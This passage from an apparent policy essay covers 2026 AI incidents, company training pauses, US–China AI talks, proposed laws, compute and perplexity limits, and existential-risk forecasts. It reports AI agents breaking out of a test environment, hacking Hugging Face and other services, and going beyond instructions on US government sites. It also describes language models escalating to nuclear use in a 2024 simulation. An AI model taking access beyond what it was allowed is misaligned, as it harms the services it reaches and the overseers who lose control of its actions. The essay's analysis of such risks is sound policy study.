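The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. The agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, so limiting the power of a capable system is only as safe as the barriers that enforce the limit. But leaving a test system connected to the internet is an ordinary mistake that can be fixed by ordinary means. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, though it later retreated from this position.

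Much of the disagreement is about whether small failures will give enough warning before a large one. There have been warnings so far, and some have led to changes. The UK institute no longer connects its hacking tests to the internet by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August, and OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki many months before the public did.

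## Attempts to slow the AI race in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each briefly slowed some of their work in 2026 to make it safer, at different times and without any agreement. These slowdowns are the first real evidence of whether competitors in the AI race can slow down. Governments discussed the dangers but set no limit on the race.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered the latest models the company meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which uses about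 a fifth as much computing power as the activity it checks.

OpenAI had a second reason to pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that an unreleased model called Astra seemed to have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development. OpenAI therefore kept a promise that put it at some disadvantage, although smaller training runs and product work continued.

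The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It announced the pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that the company expected to have to pause again.

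In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI by only about a month.

Each time, OpenAI had found a problem with its own systems that it had reason to fix whatever its rivals did. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that AI companies would hold back because of a danger they had not yet observed.

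### Anthropic's delay

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

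Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*: Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

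Anthropic's delay comes closer than OpenAI's pauses to restraint for its own sake. But smaller-scale research continued, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but neither company has yet taken the harder step of slowing down because the other did.

### Why six weeks gains only a few days

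The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the figure comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research and is probably slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working. Suppose the new model would have made their research 6 per cent faster. Getting it 42 days late costs them 6 per cent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. They can also use what they learn in the meantime to make the later training run better. (The 6 per cent is only an illustration, and not a number from the group's model.)

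Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait slows development more than a single delay would because it applies to every new model. Lifland gives the first two columns of estimates below, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the last.

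| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates agree partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence. They are also medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland's assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models, and so 84 days of waiting in total. The estimated delay is less than half that, because research continues during each wait with a model only slightly worse than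 the new one.

A company that accepts the delay alone loses more than it gains. Anthropic may get its next product six weeks later and lose customers, while everyone shares the benefit of two or three extra days. The country that pays $80 to avoid a tonne of emissions and gets back $20 faces the same problem.

If only one company stopped completely, it would gain little time, because the next company would reach the same point a few months later. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would catch up in 6 to 12 months, according to Amodei's figures for the gap, though they might take longer because they learn partly from American models. In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but the American lead is too short for that unless export controls on chips widen it or China slows down too.

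### A limit the companies could share

Many people at frontier AI companies describe the race as a coordination failure. In July, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for collective action by the companies and government measures to change their incentives. Companies may also need the government's help for legal reasons, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel.

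Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that in such an agreement developers could promise not to train models below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number usually means a more capable model. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing the next word from ten equally likely options.

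Companies could easily get round this limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter "z". Suppose the minimum perplexity allowed is 11 and an ordinary model scores 10. If one word in a hundred contains a "z", and the altered model gives each of those words a probability of one in ten billion, its perplexity rises to 12.3, which puts it within the limit while leaving it almost as useful as before.

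Pachocki acknowledged other problems, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that models also improve after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than nothing and easier to enforce than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. METR calculated from OpenAI's records that pretraining has improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, so the pauses have not visibly slowed the field.

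### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

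The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. But neither the U.S. nor China has made clear what counts as an incident or what notice it must give the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A government also can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about, such as the one in January that Anthropic itself did not find until August.

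Trump has shown little interest in going further. After meeting Xi, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

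Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated over the channel, described a mixture of cooperation and competition on 10 November. He said the two countries would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, but their interests would not always coincide. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership. Sharing safety tests fits this policy because it makes each country's AI safer without requiring either to slow down.

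Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18–19 November and agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major strikes on its own. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work. The agreement builds on one made in 2024 between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

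The Shenzhen promise would be very hard to check. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and an army could change the software an hour after an inspector left. It could also technically keep the promise while giving an officer only ten seconds to approve a hundred targets. The promise is still worth having, because neither country gains from a war that a software error starts. But it doesn't limit how capable either country's AI may become. Another summit between Trump and Xi is due in December, at the G20 meeting in Miami.

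### New laws

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption leaves the Commission without power over the companies' internal tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three US proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam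 Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The American government can act faster than that when it wants to. Parekh recounts that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But release controls don't stop a company from using a more capable model in its own research, and no American law can stop a Chinese company from training one.

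### What a binding limit would need

A limit that rivals could trust would have to start with the chips. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of them, and nearly all the most advanced ones come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan. Similarly concentrated production helped make CFCs easy to control. Governments could record each new chip as it left the factory and require its owner to report where it went. They would also have to find the millions of chips already in use, which is harder.

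Inspectors could then visit data centres and compare the chips with the register, much as American and Russian inspectors once compared missiles with a list. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so a country would struggle to hide one from satellites. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a company can use the same ones to serve customers and to train its next model.

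People disagree about what to limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei would let governments block a model that reached a dangerous level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's approach would interfere less with harmless research, but it needs reliable ways to measure danger, which do not yet exist. A cap on computing power would be cruder but depend much less on judgement.

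Either kind of limit would probably need inspectors inside the companies. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

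An agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. In the two-developer example where each side loses 200 in a disaster, a developer gains 20 by speeding up, whatever its rival does. A penalty of 30 would remove the incentive to speed up if inspectors always caught cheating. If they caught it only half the time, the expected penalty would be 15, which is less than the gain, so the penalty would have to be above 40. The penalty would also have to take effect before the cheating developer won the race.

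The obvious penalty for staying out of an agreement is to cut off the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, as the Montreal Protocol cut off trade in CFCs. But American export controls already keep many of the best chips from China, so the threat would be weaker against it. Access to more chips could be a reward for joining, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while negotiating with China over safety. The United States would then have to offer something else.

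Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Pausing first makes sense if China would rather hold back but doubts that the United States will. If China wants to win even if the United States stops, the pause would only give away part of the American lead. The United States could still reverse the pause, and China's response would help to show which situation the two countries are in.

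### The main objections

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One argument that it is infeasible is that a country could cheat in secret. But if a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and 100 days to train, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so at first inspectors need to find only large sites.

This protection weakens as researchers find cheaper ways to train. If the computing needed for the same model fell by two-thirds each year, the hidden site would soon be dangerous:

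| Years after the limit begins | Time the hidden site needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 years |
| 2 | 3 years |
| 4 | 4 months |

Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to inspect ever smaller sites, including many doing ordinary work. They could also restrict research that reduces the computing needed for training. If those needs then fell by only a third each year, the hidden site would still need more than five years at the end of the fourth year. A limit on chips alone can therefore gain several years, but probably not several decades.

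Another objection is that a limit would concentrate power. The leading companies could keep their lead if smaller rivals could not afford to comply with the rules, and a regulator that decided who could build advanced AI would have enormous influence. Kratsios has warned of "a globalist scheme of control". The danger is real, but an unrestricted race could also leave one company or government with overwhelming power. A fairly safe design would restrict only the largest projects, divide authority between several bodies and let courts review their decisions. However, restricting only large projects would become harder as training got cheaper.

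The benefits of AI are the strongest reason not to slow down. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a limit delayed it by one year. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the threshold would be 1 in 800. Anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent will probably find a year's delay worthwhile, while someone who thinks it is close to zero will not.

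The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland doubts that another year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence. If Lifland is right, a one-year delay might lose the million lives and reduce the risk very little, unless it also gave governments time to agree on a longer one.

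## How likely each threat is, and how one raises another

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity this century range from well under 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly the result of people answering different questions. For example, a forecast of human extinction leaves out a permanent tyranny, while a forecast of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity includes many from which civilisation would recover.

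### The estimates side by side

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Aird (2020) collected these estimates in a database with many others, including those from a survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks and a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

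The most thorough attempt to test such numbers by argument was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people debated their forecasts for four months. About half were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. The rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the results on nuclear weapons, and its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals. Hadshar reports the results on AI.

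Two other sources are often quoted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, gives average forecasts from the site Metaculus for March 2026.

| Source and date | Event | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Climate | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 5% | 1% | – | 19% |
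| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery | 100 years | 0–10% | 0.005% | 0.01% | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | – | 1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | – | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | – | 9% |
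| Specialists, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% | 8% | – | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | An outcome as bad as extinction | No end date | 5% | – | – | – |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | About 3% | – | – | 5% |

The tournament figures are medians, and the specialists in each column are different people (about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons). None of these sources gives a figure for a breakdown of trade.

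The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For AI, the result is 18 per cent for superforecasters and 25 per cent for specialists. For nuclear weapons, it is about 2 and 7 per cent. So the two groups disagree strongly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but much less about how likely one would be to end in extinction.

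A newer survey sets a far lower bar for "catastrophic", which could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks to be more than 5 per cent likely to turn catastrophic. Pujolas and Rossbach estimate that the current American tariffs cost the United States $110 billion a year, which would be enough to count as catastrophic under this definition.

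### How the risks have moved since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some developments in AI had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new figures because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and thought none had changed by that much.

The climate risk fell because the worst cases had become less likely. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had studied. The IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

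The nuclear risk rose because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for arms control work. A foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of that funding withdrew. Ord had kept the nuclear figure low in 2020 partly because nobody knew how the existing arsenals could cause extinction. That reason weakens if the arsenals grow, and New START has since expired without a successor.

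Ord was encouraged that governments had begun to take the danger from AI seriously, that language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that they were not agents by nature. But in 2023 the race to develop AI had spread from specialist laboratories to some of the world's largest companies. Some of his reasons for encouragement have since weakened. Ord thought that models trained on human writing might level off at about human ability, but by late 2026 they had solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. The leading companies also now sell agents, and the security incidents of 2026 involved agents.

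### How people arrive at the numbers

Ord calculated his figures by multiplying a few judgements of probability. For AI, he put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50 per cent, and the chance that they would then lose control of the future at 20 per cent, which gives 10 per cent. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war by a 2 per cent chance that it would end humanity's potential, which gives 0.1 per cent.

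The researcher Joe Carlsmith used a longer chain to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would do about $1 trillion of damage by 2070. He assigned probabilities to four steps: that such systems would be feasible (65 per cent), that people would have strong reasons to build them (80 per cent), that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that looked attractive (40 per cent), and that some of the unsafe ones would then seek power and do this much damage (65 per cent). Multiplying the four gives about 14 per cent. Raising every step by ten points would give 25 per cent, and lowering every step by ten points would give 6 per cent.

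Forecasters of nuclear war prefer to start from how often something has happened, but there has never been a nuclear catastrophe on the scale they were asked about in the tournament. Some teams used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 77 years that gives an upper limit of about 4 per cent a year, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 could be anywhere from almost zero to 95 per cent. Other teams counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events, or tried to guess how close each near miss had come. One team noted that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

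The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say, which should favour those who understand both sides. The people who did this best also gave lower risks. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24 per cent, against 3 per cent for the whole group. But the top fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether those who are good at guessing other people's opinions are also more accurate about the distant future.

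The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

The choice of participants also matters. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the specialists dropped out before the end, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

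Wording can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. The odds version seems to have included examples of very rare events, which may explain much of the drop. Specialists would probably be harder to sway, but nobody has shown by how much. In the survey of AI researchers, the median answer ranged from 5 to 10 per cent depending on how the question described the disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines presented the 5 per cent figure as what "researchers think", though a median of 5 per cent means only that half of them gave that answer or a lower one.

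Ord warned that each figure in *The Precipice* could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird replied, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that even this seemed surprisingly confident, and that Ord had not made clear whether the figure for AI included misuse or a gradual loss of control. Aird seems right about the confidence, because two well-informed groups still differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI after four months of discussion. The estimates are also far from independent, because many of the people who give them have read each other's. They support the view, shared by nearly every source in the table, that AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but they are not good enough to establish how much more likely.

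### How forecasters have done on AI so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score only 32 per cent on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy, and most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

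The tournament's early results show the same error. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists an 8.6 per cent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

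People have forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests, but 20 points too low on one that measures hacking skill.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress should raise their forecasts of catastrophe only to the extent that those forecasts depended on slow progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked some of the participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. The superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Even on that assumption, the specialists' estimate was six times as high. Most of their disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, which scores on mathematics tests cannot settle.

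A forecaster's record cannot settle the disagreement either, because accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress weakens the case for preferring their low estimates, but it does not show that the specialists' high estimates are right.

### Why separate percentages mislead

A table of separate risks also does not show how one threat can add to another. Ord distinguishes risks from risk factors, which seldom cause an existential catastrophe themselves but make one from another source more likely.

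Suppose a great-power war has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI is 5 per cent if there is no war and 10 per cent if there is one, because governments at war take more risks. The overall chance is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

The possibility of war adds one percentage point to the total risk, even if a war could never end humanity by itself. More generally, a risk factor with probability p that raises another risk from r₀ to r₁ adds p(r₁ − r₀) to the total.

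A table like the one above would list the whole 6 per cent under AI. Someone deciding whether to fund war prevention would see a tiny number in the war column and miss most of the benefit. But adding the extra point to the war column would count it twice if the AI column stayed at 6 per cent.

Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times Ord's figure for nuclear war as a direct cause. Ord estimated that eliminating climate change would lower the total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, partly because it would free money and international goodwill for other problems.

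Clare calculated a 45 per cent chance of a great-power war by 2100, which can be used to check Ord's figure for war. For the threat of war to add 1.7 points on average, an actual war would have to add 1.7/0.45, or about 3.8 points. The total risk would be about 15 per cent in a century without such a war and 19 per cent in a century with one. That is quite a small increase for a war between nuclear powers, so Ord's guess does not look too high if one accepts the other numbers.

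Long chains of risk factors add much less. In the example above, suppose a breakdown of trade has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of war from 20 to 25 per cent. On average, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of war. Each of those points adds 0.05 points to the risk from AI, so the breakdown of trade adds 0.075 points to that risk, or about 1 in 1,300. That is close to the 1 in 1,000 that Ord gives for climate change as a direct cause, but it depends on two uncertain links instead of one.

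These links are also harder to forecast than single events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast might not show how much one threat raises another. If an AI catastrophe were twice as likely in a world with a great-power war, quarrels over AI might have caused both. Preventing the war would then reduce the risk from AI by less than the comparison suggests.

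### Trade breakdown and war

Countries that trade with each other have more to lose by fighting. In Fearon's bargaining model, suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 100 and each would lose 20 in a war, so that each would accept any share above 30 rather than fight. If war also ended trade worth 10 to each side, each would accept any share above 20, so there would be more ways to divide the territory that both sides preferred to war.

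Studies of past conflicts give this some support. In the 1990s the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer armed disputes. Critics replied that conflict also reduces trade, and that trade's effect on peace could disappear in models that allowed for this. In 2008 the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that their trade with other countries makes it more likely because the two then depend less on each other.

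If they are right, recent changes in trade are worrying, because the United States now buys much less directly from China and both countries have found other partners. But American firms still rely indirectly on Chinese parts, so the shift is smaller than it looks.

Trade did not prevent the First World War, although Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. Cutting off trade helped cause the war between Japan and the United States. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America, which stopped the supply in the summer of 1941 in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years, so they had a reason to fight before they grew weaker. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues from cases like this that the trade a country expects in future matters more for whether it goes to war than the trade it has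 now.

An ordinary tariff is therefore probably a weak risk factor for war, because it raises prices without threatening a country's survival. An embargo on something a country cannot replace is much more dangerous. American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China fall between the two. China can make less advanced chips itself, and its armed forces could still function without the best ones. But a Chinese government that expected to fall permanently behind in AI might reason much as Japan did.

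### Warming and armed conflict

In 2009 Marshall Burke and colleagues found that civil war in Africa was about 4.5 percentage points more common in years that were 1°C warmer. The following year Halvard Buhaug showed that this result did not hold under other definitions of civil war and other statistical models. In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Burke and Edward Miguel reviewed 60 studies and found that conflict between groups was about 14 per cent more frequent when temperature or rainfall was one standard deviation more extreme than usual. Other researchers objected to how the review had chosen and combined the studies. Many studies also cover mainly places that already have wars, which makes it hard to see where bad weather does not lead to war.

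Katharine Mach and colleagues brought some of the rival researchers together in 2019. The 11 experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, and estimated that it accounted for 3 to 20 per cent of the risk over the past century. They thought poverty and weak government mattered much more. On average, they gave a 13 per cent chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26 per cent chance that 4°C would. UNEP's forecast of 2.8°C is between those two levels of warming.

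Nearly all this evidence is about civil wars, which seldom draw in great powers on both sides. The most worrying link to a larger war may be through India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons and share rivers fed partly by melting glaciers. In 2025, India suspended the treaty that divides the water of the Indus, though after a terrorist attack and not because of a drought. Warming is likely to make some wars more frequent, but there is little evidence that it affects great-power war.

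### Great-power rivalry and haste in AI

In Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model, hostility makes an AI race more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also lists war among the things that could increase the risk from AI.

The best direct evidence is what governments say and do. President Trump has given America's lead over China as a reason not to slow down, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. History also suggests that fear of a rival can outlast the evidence for it. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. By late 1944 it had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because of that evidence.

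But the companies would probably be racing even if governments weren't encouraging them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already competing before the US government took much interest, and Microsoft's challenge to Google in 2023 was a contest between two American firms over internet search. The main effect of international rivalry may be to make governments unwilling to restrain a race that started for commercial reasons.

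An actual war could even slow AI down. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, so a war there might stop their production for years, at least until other countries had built factories. In the example with the 20 per cent chance of war, a war raised the risk from AI from 5 to 10 per cent. A war that destroyed the chip supply might instead lower that risk for a decade, though the war itself would do enormous harm. Years of intense rivalry without a war could be worse for AI safety, because countries would still be rushing to develop AI and would still have the chips to do it.

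### AI and nuclear stability

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making it easier to find the weapons a country would need to strike back. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missile launchers, and a rival can find and destroy 60 per cent of them in a surprise attack. The 20 that survive are enough to retaliate. If AI analysis of satellite images raised that share to 98 per cent, only one launcher would survive, and missile defences might stop its missile. Each country would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis. Countries with many submarines would have less to fear, because submarines are much harder to find.

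This could happen even if the technology did not work. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation argued in 2018 that a country's beliefs about its rival's AI could matter as much as what that AI could do. A government that only suspected its rival could see its launchers might build more of them, or let field officers fire without waiting for orders.

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to use far more than five. If a faster system had sent its warnings straight to Soviet leaders, nobody might have been in a position to question them. To prevent this, American and Chinese leaders have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions.

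A 2024 experiment gives some evidence of how AI systems behave when they make the decisions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated crisis. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons. The models were much weaker than those of 2026 and had no information about the real consequences, so the experiment is more useful as an argument against handing control to AI than as a forecast of what armies will do.

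AI might equally make false alarms rarer by comparing data from many more sensors than a person could watch. The danger that better detection poses to nuclear forces seems harder to avoid, because the satellites and software that can guide an attack also have many other uses.

### How AI could help states verify and agree

AI that helps find hidden weapons could also help inspectors. Since the 1963 test ban, seismologists have become much better at telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and many now use machine learning to pick out weaker signals. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, has been developing software that searches footage from its surveillance cameras so inspectors can focus on the few minutes that look suspicious.

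A more ambitious idea is to have an AI system inspect things a country might refuse to show a rival's inspectors, such as the design of a warhead or the code of its best AI model. The system could examine either one, report only whether it complied with the treaty, and then be erased. Both sides would have to trust the system, but developers cannot yet rule out hidden faults in their own models, and each government would suspect the other of tampering with it. Simple tools that people can check, such as a program that counts missile silos in satellite images, are likely to be useful much sooner.

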